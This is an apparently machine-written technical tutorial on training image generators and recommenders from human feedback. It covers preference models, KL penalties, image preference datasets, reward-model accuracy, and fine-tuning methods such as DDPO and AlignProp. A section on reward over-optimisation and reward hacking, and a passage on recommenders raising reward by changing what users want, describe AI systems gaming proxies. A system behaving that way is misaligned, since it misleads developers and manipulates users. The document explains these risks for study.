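# Learning from human feedback in image generation and recommender systems

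## How a system learns from human feedback

Learning from human feedback means training an AI system on people's reactions to what it produces. Developers use it when they cannot express what they want as a formula. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in image generation, where a developer wants more beautiful images with better composition but no equation measures those qualities. The developer therefore picks a proxy, a quantity that a computer can measure and that should rise and fall with the real goal.

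The method became widely known through chatbots such as ChatGPT, but developers also use it for image generators and recommender systems. They tune image generators on people's judgements of pictures. They train recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, on what users click, watch, like and say. In both cases the model being trained is the policy, a rule that picks an image for a prompt or items for a user.

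### The two systems in outline

Most image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Training mixes random noise into a real picture. In the flow version, the mixture at time t is (1 − t) × picture + t × noise, so t = 0 is the clean picture and t = 1 is pure noise. A neural network receives the mixture and the caption, and learns to predict the direction from picture to noise, called the velocity. To make a new image, the program starts from fresh noise at t = 1, computes the velocity, moves the image a small distance the opposite way, and repeats until t = 0. Broad shapes appear first and fine detail last. FLUX Dev, a widely used flow model, takes 50 such steps by default, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats diffusion and flow as views of one idea, and the difference seldom matters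 for human feedback. Other generators are autoregressive, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). They build an image piece by piece in sequence, much as a language model builds a sentence.

A recommender matches users with items. In the standard design, described in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model represents the user and each item as lists of numbers, and compares the user's list with each item's to score the item. It then sorts the items by score and shows the top few. Scoring a whole catalogue this way takes a lot of computation, so large services first retrieve a rough shortlist and rank only that. xAI's *Phoenix*, the code that ranks posts on the social network X, works this way, with one stage that finds candidates among millions of items and another that orders the smaller set. According to X's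 published description, a post's final score is a weighted combination of the probabilities that the user will engage with it in various ways. The weights can change which post ranks higher. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.20, and ranks above a post with chances of 15% and 0.2%, which scores 0.17. If a reply also counted 1, the second post would rank higher, with a score of 0.152 against 0.11.

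### Collect, fit, train, test

Both systems collect feedback, fit a reward to it, train the policy on the reward, and test the result. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes all four steps for a working image generator. Human annotators scored images from 1 to 5 for quality and for fidelity, meaning correct structure and no AI artefacts. The team then fine-tuned reward models, which take in both images and text, to predict such scores. During training, the generator made a group of images for each prompt, the reward models scored them, and the training algorithm made the above-average images more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

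For the test, people voted between pairs of images without knowing which model had made each one. The system's Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, rose from 1115 to 1193. Under the usual Elo formula, a 78-point lead means the new model would win about 61% of votes against the older one.

In a recommender, the feedback is mostly a log of users' behaviour, and the second and third steps can almost merge. If a model predicts how likely each user is to click each item, sorting items by that prediction is already a policy. More elaborate systems train a separate policy. These include generative recommenders, which produce item identifiers one token at a time, as a language model produces words.

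### Turning choices into scores

According to Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, the most common form of feedback is a preference pair: two outputs for the same request, with a record of which one a person preferred. A training algorithm needs a number for each output, though, and a pair gives only an order. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, bridges the gap. It assumes that every output has a score and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the difference:

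P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores and e is the constant 2.718. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. (Elo is the same formula in other units, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of score.)

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for one pair is usually minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred image one point higher than the other, and 1.31, with a larger correction, if it scores that image one point lower.

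Only the gaps between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 is meaningless by itself, and raw scores from two different reward models are not comparable. The formula also treats different kinds of disagreement the same way. If 73% of raters choose A, the best fit is a gap of 1, whether every rater wavers between the two options or 27% firmly dislike A.

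Recommenders use the same mathematics. Hou and colleagues list a standard loss of exactly this form, in which the "preferred" item is one the user interacted with and the other is one the user did not. This makes a strong assumption, because a person who never clicked an item may never have seen it. A reward model can also learn from scores instead of pairs. Xu and colleagues tried both pairs and 1-to-5 scores, and chose the scores after comparing sample images from the two training runs.

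### Training on the reward without drifting too far

The obvious next move is to train the policy to get the highest reward it can. In practice developers usually subtract a cost for moving away from the starting point. The objective, which appears in nearly the same form in Liu and colleagues and in a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is to maximise

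E[r(c, x)] − λ × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The symbols mean the following:

- c is the request: a prompt, or a user together with the moment and setting.
- x is the output that the policy picks.
- r(c, x) is the reward model's score for that output.
- E is the average over many requests and over the outputs the policy gives for them.
- p is the policy, written as a probability for each possible output.
- p_ref is the reference model, the frozen copy from before preference training.
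- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output the policy produces, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and average. It is zero when the two models agree completely.
- λ sets the price of moving. Many papers write it as β.

The subtracted term is the KL penalty. A toy case shows what it does. Suppose the reference model answers the prompt "a beach" with a sunset half the time and a midday scene the other half, and the reward model gives sunsets 1 and midday scenes 0. With λ = 1:

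| Share of sunsets | Expected reward | KL | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The best policy shows sunsets 73% of the time, and a policy that shows only sunsets does worse than no training. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises the best share of sunsets above 99.99%, so this one setting can determine whether the generator keeps much variety. Multiplying each output's reference probability by e^(r/λ), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the best policy exactly.

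An image model can produce the same picture along many different paths through the noise, so the exact KL is impractical to compute. Engineers instead penalise departures from the original model at each denoising step. The penalty is the same for a shift towards better pictures as for an equally large shift towards worse ones.

### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model is only roughly right, and training favours any output the model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Past some point, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. This is reward over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is the specific way a system earns an undeserved score, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a reward for legible lettering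 in images, which a policy can raise while the rest of the picture gets worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with language models of the GPT-3 generation, so the result is now dated, and it only illustrates the general pattern for images and feeds. Asking people to judge outputs at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large one's choices to serve as proxies, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the true reward.

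One of their methods was best-of-n sampling: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method the true reward followed

true reward = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, α describes the early gain and β how quickly the gain erodes. (This β has nothing to do with the price of the KL penalty.) Take α = 1 and β = 0.1, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from the experiment:

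| Distance d | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

True reward peaks at d = 5, falls back to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the model is worse than before training began. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show the decline. Best-of-n could not reach these distances in practice. Getting to d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, while the largest run in the experiment used 60,000 and reached about 3.2. For reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself by trial and reward, the fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls, but with different constants.

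Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn in true reward to optimisation moving the policy towards outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, a reward model that has learned that longer answers tend to be better will keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the downturn. If half the variation in proxy scores is noise, about half of any apparent gain is real, so true reward still rises, but more slowly than the proxy score.

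Larger reward models were more robust in the experiments, as were those trained on more data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early, since the policy halted sooner on the same curve and reached no higher peak. According to the paper, this finding may depend on the training settings, so I would not assume it applies to the penalty in general.

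*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. They found that the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL. The formula fitted well as M went from 600 to 300,000, though a plain logarithm did nearly as well in several of the tests. A reward model again stood in for people in these experiments.

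### Raters leave, users stay

Learning from feedback in this way assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. This is nearly true for image raters. A rater judges a finished picture and leaves, so nothing the generator learns afterwards can change what that person liked. A developer who doubts the result can also hire new raters who have never seen the model's images.

A recommender learns from its users' feedback, but its recommendations may also change what those users want. Someone who is shown cooking videos every evening for a month may come to want more of them. Clicks and reward then rise partly because the user's preferences have changed. A policy can therefore increase its reward by finding what a person wants or by changing what the person wants, and the two can look the same in a log of clicks. Only experiments can settle whether real recommenders cause such a preference shift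 and how large it is.

The KL penalty offers little protection because it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not how much the user has changed. A small change in a feed, repeated daily, might add up to a large change in a person. The over-optimisation curve doesn't account for changes in users either, because the experiment used a fixed stand-in for human judgement. A service also cannot bring in fresh judges, as the image developer does, because it needs to know what these particular users want, and they have already been using the feed.

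## Collecting judgements of images and training a reward model

To build a reward model for images, a developer has to choose the prompts, the judges and the question the judges answer. These choices limit the reward model and any image generator trained with it, because training cannot recover preferences that the judges did not record.

### Where the prompts come from

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) used templates to combine 25 objects with colours, numbers and backgrounds, producing prompts such as "two blue dogs in the forest". People can largely agree on whether an image matches such a prompt, and the labels show where the generator fails. Raters approved 70% of the images that tested colour but only 34% of those that tested counting. However, the templates leave out mood, style and most of what people want from an image generator.

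Later datasets mostly use real prompts. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts, with an algorithm that favoured prompts unlike those it had already picked. But *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that about 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name one artist, Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% name the website ArtStation. A generator that never learned these names would do badly on such prompts for reasons unrelated to quality.

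Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence, and added captions of ordinary photographs. The new prompts make images easier to judge but specify less. When ChatGPT rewrote a request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, it dropped the oil painting, so a rater who saw the new version could not mark down an image for ignoring that style.

### Who judges

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which people judged images generated from their own prompts. The app showed two images, the user picked one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the loser. An outsider has to guess what the writer of a prompt had in mind. When friends and colleagues of the researchers judged the same pairs, they matched the users' choices only 68% of the time, on a measure where random scores get 57%.

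Collecting judgements this way gave the team less control. They had to ban people who judged implausibly fast, and a few popular prompts accounted for much of the data. Wu and colleagues calculated that under 5% of the distinct prompts appeared more than 50 times each, but these supplied 35% of the examples. To compensate, Kirstain and colleagues gave an example less weight the more often its prompt occurred.

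Public comparison sites now collect the same kind of feedback on a larger scale. On Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote between two models' images without knowing which model made which. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, covering more than 100 image models.

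Hired raters cost money, but a developer can train and check them. The ImageReward annotators followed a rulebook in which realism and harmlessness usually outranked a close match to the prompt. Such rules make the labels more consistent, but the reward model then learns the rules as well as people's taste. Wu and colleagues left more room for taste. Their first Human Preference Score used 25,000 choices by users of the chat service Discord. For version 2, they employed 57 contractors without art training and could keep someone who disagreed with the checkers but gave good reasons.

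Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) set stricter requirements in *HPSv3*. Annotators first had to match the verdict of professional artists on 16 of 20 test pairs, and 9 to 19 of them then judged each pair in the dataset. Such screening removes careless annotators, and probably also some careful ones with unusual taste. Annotators may also differ from the eventual users in age, country or culture.

### What to ask them

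Lee and colleagues asked raters to label each image good or bad according to whether it matched its prompt, or to skip it. Raters can give such a label in seconds, and they can mark every image for a prompt as bad, which they could not do by choosing between two images. However, the labels do not show how well an image matches its prompt, and they cover only what raters were asked about. After fine-tuning on these labels, the generator sometimes made garish, oversaturated images. The researchers suspected that raters, who had not been told to look for this fault, had labelled similar images in the training data as good.

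Choosing the better of two images suits matters of taste, where people find it hard to rate something on an absolute scale. In a pilot, Kirstain and colleagues found that showing users two images with a tie option gave better agreement and kept them more engaged than showing two images without ties, or four images. Ranking produces more pairs for the effort, because a ranking of k images gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Wu and colleagues had one person rank each of 107,515 groups of four images, which gave 645,090 training pairs. These pairs contain less information than 645,090 separate judgements would, since one misplaced image can make three pairs wrong.

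A choice also comes without its reason. The winner may have better light, a more accurate subject or fewer deformed hands, and the label is the same in each case. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, tried to record the reasons. For 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images, three annotators each did the following:

- mark the spots that looked physically wrong or did not match the prompt, with each mark covering a small disc;
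- click the words of the prompt that the image had left out or got wrong;
- give scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, beauty and overall quality.

All three annotators gave the same score for about a quarter of the images, and their scores were within one point of each other for about 85%. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on users' choices in Pick-a-Pic, had a correlation of 0.35 with the annotators' scores for match to the prompt, but only 0.01 with their scores for plausibility. Only about 10% of the images had no faults in plausibility, so users may often have been choosing between two flawed images on other grounds. A model trained on the new annotations had a correlation of 0.69 with the plausibility scores.

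Marked regions also let a program repaint just the faulty part of an image. They take more work to collect, and they are less suited to missing objects, which have no location to mark. Liang and colleagues also trained a model to find the words in a prompt that the image didn't match, but it found only about a third of them.

People can also write down their reasons. Written criticism can in principle describe any fault, but a program has to turn it into a score or an edit. *RPO* (2025) tested this step with criticism written by AI. GPT-4o gave better editing instructions when it worked directly from the image than when it wrote a critique first. This is weak evidence about human critics, but it does show that adding a written critique does not always help. According to *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), it was not yet clear which kind of feedback was best to collect. Comparing the main datasets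 does not settle this, because they differ in prompts, raters and images as well as in what they asked raters.

| Dataset | Prompts | Raters | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Templates | 2 labellers | 27,528 images, good/bad/skip |
| ImageReward, 2023 | 8,878 from users | Hired annotators | 136,892 pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic, 2023 | 37,523, written by the raters | 4,375 app users | 583,747 pairs |
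| HPD v2, 2023 (for HPS v2) | Rewritten user prompts, photo captions | 57 contractors | 798,090 pairs |
| RichHF-18K, 2023 (Liang and colleagues) | From Pick-a-Pic | 3 annotators per image | 18,000 images with marks and scores |
| HPDv3, 2025 (for HPSv3) | User prompts, photo captions | Mostly 9–19 annotators per pair | 1.17 million pairs |
| Arena votes, 2025–26 | Written by the raters | Site visitors | About 5 million pairs |

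The Pick-a-Pic row describes the training data for PickScore. A later release has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

### From an image and a prompt to a score

A reward model almost always starts from a network that already relates pictures to words. PickScore and HPS v2 start from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on captioned images. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for the prompt, and the score is

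score = (text list · image list) × T

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and T is a learned scale. Before preference training, this score measures how well the words fit the picture. Preference training adjusts the encoders so that the score also rises with other qualities people liked. Kirstain and colleagues completed this training in less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

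CLIP compresses the image and the prompt separately and compares them only at the end. ImageReward uses BLIP, a network that uses the image while processing the words, and adds a scoring head, a small network that turns the resulting features into one number. The model soon began to memorise its training data, so the team froze 70% of the layers.

Current reward models use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, and replace the step that would choose the next word with the scoring head. Ban and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter model with a single-layer head, which takes as input the model's internal state at a marker placed after the image. HPSv3 uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, and most of its advantage seems to come from using that model. When Ma and colleagues trained different networks on the same data, CLIP predicted 63.5% of the HPDv3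 test choices, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL predicted 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version predicted 76.9%.

HPSv3 also predicts a standard deviation for each score to account for uncertain labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two scores are exact and differ by 2, there is an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scored image. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, that chance drops to about 73%, and a label that contradicts the model adds less to the training loss. Predicting the standard deviation raised accuracy by 0.6 points on HPDv3 and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic.

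### One training step

Suppose a rater preferred image A to image B. A frozen network has turned each image, together with the prompt, into two features, with values of 1.0 and 0.2 for A and 0.4 and 0.8 for B (real networks produce thousands of features). The scoring head multiplies the features by weights, currently 0.5 and 1.0, and adds the products.

1. **Score both images.** A gets 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.7. B gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.0.
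2. **Predict the choice.** The gap is −0.3, so the predicted chance of A winning is 1 / (1 + e^0.3) = 0.426.
3. **Compute the loss.** Minus the logarithm of 0.426 is 0.85.
4. **Change the weights.** Each weight moves by the learning rate × (1 − 0.426) × (A's feature − B's feature). With a learning rate of 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.17 to 0.67 and the second falls by 0.17 to 0.83.
5. **Check the result.** A now scores 0.84 and B 0.93. The predicted chance of A winning is 0.48, and the loss is 0.74.

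The model still ranks the pair wrongly, but another such step would put A ahead. If the label were a tie, PickScore's loss would replace the 1 in (1 − 0.426) with 0.5, making the correction about an eighth as large. Real training averages the changes over a batch of pairs, 128 for PickScore, and uses a far smaller learning rate, around 0.000003. It usually adjusts some or all of the underlying network as well as the head.

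### How accurate a reward model can be

Developers test a reward model on pairs it has not trained on and count how often it picks the image that people picked. Ma and colleagues compared several models in this way:

| Reward model | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
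| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Percentages from different columns are not comparable because some sets of image pairs are harder than others. Lee and colleagues reported about 80%, but they used template prompts. PickScore and HPS v2 each beat the other on the test built from the same raters' judgements as its own training data, so part of what a reward model learns is specific to one group of people and one set of images.

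Disagreement between people also limits a reward model's accuracy. Suppose 80% of people prefer image A to image B. Two people picked at random will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A reward model that always picks A will match a random person 80% of the time, and no model can do better. So a model can score above the human agreement rate without judging images better than people do.

Some pairs divide people more than others. If two people agree on a fraction *a* of all pairs, and the test records one person's choice for each pair, the highest possible accuracy lies between *a* and

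(1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

Annotators for ImageReward agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy at predicting one annotator's choices somewhere between 65% and 78%. The upper figure applies if every pair of images is equally divisive, and the lower one if people are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. HPSv3, with a much larger network and several times the data, improved on ImageReward by less than two points on ImageReward's test set. One would expect such a small gain near the ceiling, although the agreement figure is uncertain because it comes from only 778 pairs.

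Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore superhuman because it scored 70.5% against 68.0% for their human judges. But those judges had not written the prompts, and a gap that small on 500 test examples could be due to chance.

Averaging over raters gives a less noisy target. In the HPD v2 test, one person agreed with another 78.1% of the time and with the average ranking of several people 85.0% of the time. HPS v2 scored 83.3%, so it was slightly worse than a typical rater at predicting the group's ranking, and HPSv3 is about as good as a typical rater. If 80% of people prefer image A, a majority vote of nine raters will choose it about 98% of the time, but it costs nine times as much as asking one rater.

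A developer can also discard pairs that people disagree on, as Ma and colleagues did for the pairs their annotators judged. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the reward model trains on fewer close calls. Close calls matter because training a generator typically involves comparing several of its own images. Wu and colleagues found that when raters compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with other generators, they agreed 93% of the time for the much weaker GLIDE and 65% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A reward model is therefore likely to be less accurate when used to train a generator than a test with a wide range of images would suggest.

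The ceiling applies to a model that gives an image the same score for everyone. If the data record who made each choice, a developer can model each person's preferences separately. Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to fit rewards to 631 individual users.

Even a modest reward model can compare whole generators well, because random errors cancel out over thousands of images, although errors that always go in the same direction do not. HPSv3's ranking of 11 generators had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.81 for PickScore and 0.30 for CLIP.

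### Cheaper substitutes for human judges

A vision-language model can score images without being trained on human preferences. One method is to ask the model whether the image shows what the prompt describes and use the probability of "yes" as the reward. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) lists this method, called VQAScore, among the reward models in use. It is better at checking what an image shows than at predicting which image people will prefer. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL a similar question. Its answers matched only 56.6% of the human choices in the ImageReward test, but it judged the positions of objects better than HPSv3 did.

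An AI judge can also compare two images directly. Its answer may depend on which image comes first, so Ban and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders. Judges can still disagree with each other. Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured one fine-tuned generator over the original version 46% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 52% of the time.

Checklists replace one broad question with many narrow ones. Ban and colleagues used a language model to split each of 10,000 prompts into an average of 18 yes/no questions, and a vision-language model to answer them for each image. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. For "two red birds on a wooden fence", the questions might be whether there are birds, whether there are two, whether they are red, whether there is a fence, whether it is wooden, and whether the birds are on it. If the image shows two red birds but no fence, the last two questions automatically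 count as "no", and the image scores 3 out of 6.

Unlike a preference score, a checklist shows which part of a request failed. But an ugly picture can still get full marks, and so can one full of unwanted objects, unless someone adds questions about them. The result also depends on the questions being right, and Ban and colleagues did not have people check theirs.

Object detectors can assess an even narrower range of qualities. A detector draws a box around each object it recognises, and a program then checks the number, colour and position of the boxed objects. GenEval, a widely used test of image generators, works this way. The method suits prompts such as "three cups to the left of a plate", but it cannot assess "a melancholy harbour", style, or objects the detector cannot recognise.

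Text readers check lettering. In the version that Ban and colleagues used, a model transcribes all the text in the image without access to the prompt, so the prompt cannot influence the reading. Each requested phrase then earns

0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × share of words found

If the prompt asks for a sign reading "OPEN LATE" and the image shows "OPEN LATF", the exact match is 0, the similarity is about 0.89 and half the requested words are present, for a combined score of 0.37. This partial credit lets training reward a near miss more than gibberish. The formula has no term for the rest of the picture or for unrequested text.

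A developer can also create comparisons without asking raters for them, by keeping the image and changing the text. Lee and colleagues took images that raters had approved for "red dog" and trained the reward model to pick that prompt over "green dog" and other alternatives, which improved its accuracy on new prompts. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) used no human preferences and trained a scoring head to rate a web caption above an altered copy. The choice of alterations determines what the reward measures. Two heads trained on different halves of the altered captions scored the same on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points on a test of detecting descriptions of things not in the image.

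## Fine-tuning an image model on human preferences

A diffusion or flow model generates an image in dozens of small steps, but people judge only the finished image. Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how they use that judgement to update the network weights used in those steps.

In an early approach, Lee and colleagues generated a fixed set of images, scored them, and trained the model on them in the ordinary way, giving more weight to those with high scores. The model can only learn to imitate the best of what it already makes, and it gets no feedback on the images it makes as training changes it. Xu and colleagues, who built ImageReward, tried this method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, with prompts from real users. People preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the original's only 39.5% of the time.

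### Denoising steps as actions: DDPO and DPOK

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when a program scores the finished image.

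This framing gets round an obstacle: the probability of a whole finished picture is impractical to compute. The probability of a single step is easy, provided the sampler is random. Such a sampler draws the next picture from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts and whose width is fixed in advance. The direction in which to change the weights is then

E[ r(c, x_0) × Σ ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

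Here x_t is the image with t steps to go, x_0 is the finished image, Σ adds up all the steps, and ∇ means the change in weights that most increases the expression after it. For example, at one step the network might predict a centre of 0.50 for one pixel, with a bell curve of width 0.10, and the random draw might land on 0.58. If the finished image gets a positive reward, the update moves the centre towards 0.58, with a strength of (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.10² = 8 times the reward. A negative reward moves the centre away from 0.58. Most of these changes are accidental, since that pixel may have had nothing to do with the score, and the helpful ones add up only over many images.

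One round of training goes as follows:

1. Generate a batch of images and store every intermediate picture.
2. Score the finished images.
3. For each step of each image, compute the gradient of the log probability and multiply it by that image's reward.
4. Average the results and adjust the weights.
5. Discard the images and start again with the new model.

A second version of DDPO makes the last step less wasteful by reusing each batch for several updates. It multiplies every term by the ratio of the denoising step's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio so one batch cannot move the model far. This version did slightly better than the first.

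Black and colleagues tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three rewards: small image files, large image files, and a beauty score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. DDPO beat reward-weighted training on all three. They also trained the generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", with a reward based on how closely a vision-language model's description of each image matched the prompt. The original generator never succeeded on some of these prompts, so training on them alone would have given it nothing to learn from, but training on many prompts at once improved its results on them too. The improvement carried over to new animals and to a new activity, taking an exam. Nearly all the images also became cartoonish, although the reward did not directly favour that style. Animals doing chores may be more common in cartoons than in photographs, or the vision-language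 model may recognise cartoons more easily.

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, worked out the same idea independently and added a KL penalty. They proved that the KL divergence between the two models' finished pictures is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the separate steps, so they penalised the sum:

E[r(c, x_0)] − λ × Σ KL(step under the policy ‖ same step under the reference model)

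When both bell curves have the same width, each term is just the squared distance between their centres, divided by twice the width squared.

DPOK fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time, with ImageReward as the reward, and compared the result with supervised fine-tuning on the same number of images, 20,000. Eight raters preferred the DPOK images on average, both for quality and for match to the prompt. One run corrected a bias in the original model, which tended to draw whiskey for the prompt "Four roses" because a whiskey brand has that name. The fine-tuned model drew flowers. Training on 104 prompts together raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55, while a separate beauty score rose only from 5.39 to 5.43. That run took longer and needed more tuning than the single-prompt runs.

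Policy gradients can use any number as the reward, including a file size, an object count or a person's rating. But one number per image provides very little information for adjusting millions of weights. The method also uses a lot of memory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used DDPO as a baseline, could fit only two denoising steps per image into memory. Processing the steps one at a time and adding up their gradients avoids this limit but takes longer.

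Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) object in *Explore or Converge?* that these methods give every step the same final reward. Early steps are mostly noise and have little to do with the score. Late steps can only alter details, and further training on them mostly raises the score without improving the image. The researchers therefore apply the preference reward only to the middle steps.

### Passing the gradient through the picture: ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp

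Most reward models are neural networks, so a program can work out how the score would change if any pixel changed. Policy gradients ignore this information. The methods in this family use it, through the chain rule:

change in score per weight = change in score per pixel × change in pixel per weight

Computing the second factor requires backpropagating through every denoising step that shaped the pixel, which causes two problems. The program must store in memory what the network computed at each step. The gradient can also grow at every step. Growth of 20% per step would multiply it by about 9,100 over 50 steps.

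Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced alongside ImageReward, avoids both problems by going back only one step. They followed the scores of images for one landscape prompt over 40 denoising steps, each time asking the network to jump straight to its best guess of the finished picture. Up to step 15 all the guesses scored badly. After step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore does the following:

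1. Denoise without tracking gradients, up to a random step between 30 and 40.
2. Run the network once more with gradients on, and jump to the predicted finished picture.
3. Score it, and adjust the weights to raise the score.
4. Alternate this with ordinary training on captioned images, which slows overfitting to the reward.

People preferred the fine-tuned model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 real prompts, and in 58.5% on 90 deliberately hard ones.

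Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) showed in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that the gradient can go back through all 50 steps, a method they called DRaFT. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) described a similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* and calculated how much memory it needs. Training Stable Diffusion normally takes about 20 gigabytes for one image, so 50 chained steps would take about a terabyte. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) halves the memory by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, here 800,000 numbers in place of 800 million. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed, which brings the total down to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

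The three groups disagree about how many steps the gradient should pass through. Xu and colleagues reported that training only the very last step was unstable and gave bad results. Clark and colleagues found that training the last step alone improved results most for the computation used, slightly ahead of ReFL, and that results got worse beyond about ten steps because the gradients exploded. Their fastest version, DRaFT-LV, also adds a little noise to each finished image twice and trains on removing it, which roughly doubled the speed of learning for about 10% more computation. Prabhudesai and colleagues got higher average rewards by going back further, with 2.91 for one step, 3.14 for ten, and 3.30 for a random number between 0 and 50. However, going back through every step each time ruined the model within two passes over the training prompts, after which it drew the same image whatever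 the prompt. The setups differ too much to settle the question, and the groups mostly measured success by the reward itself, so a higher number may only mean that a method exploited the reward faster.

These methods are fast. On four graphics processors, AlignProp reached a given HPS v2 score in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Clark and colleagues measured a larger gap, over 200-fold, on the beauty score. They compared against a re-run of DDPO because a bug had affected the original paper's results. People in the AlignProp study preferred its images to DDPO's 82% of the time for quality and 64% for match to the prompt. However, after equal rounds of training, DDPO had reached a score of only 2.87 against AlignProp's 3.30, so the votes may reflect AlignProp's faster training more than the quality DDPO would eventually reach.

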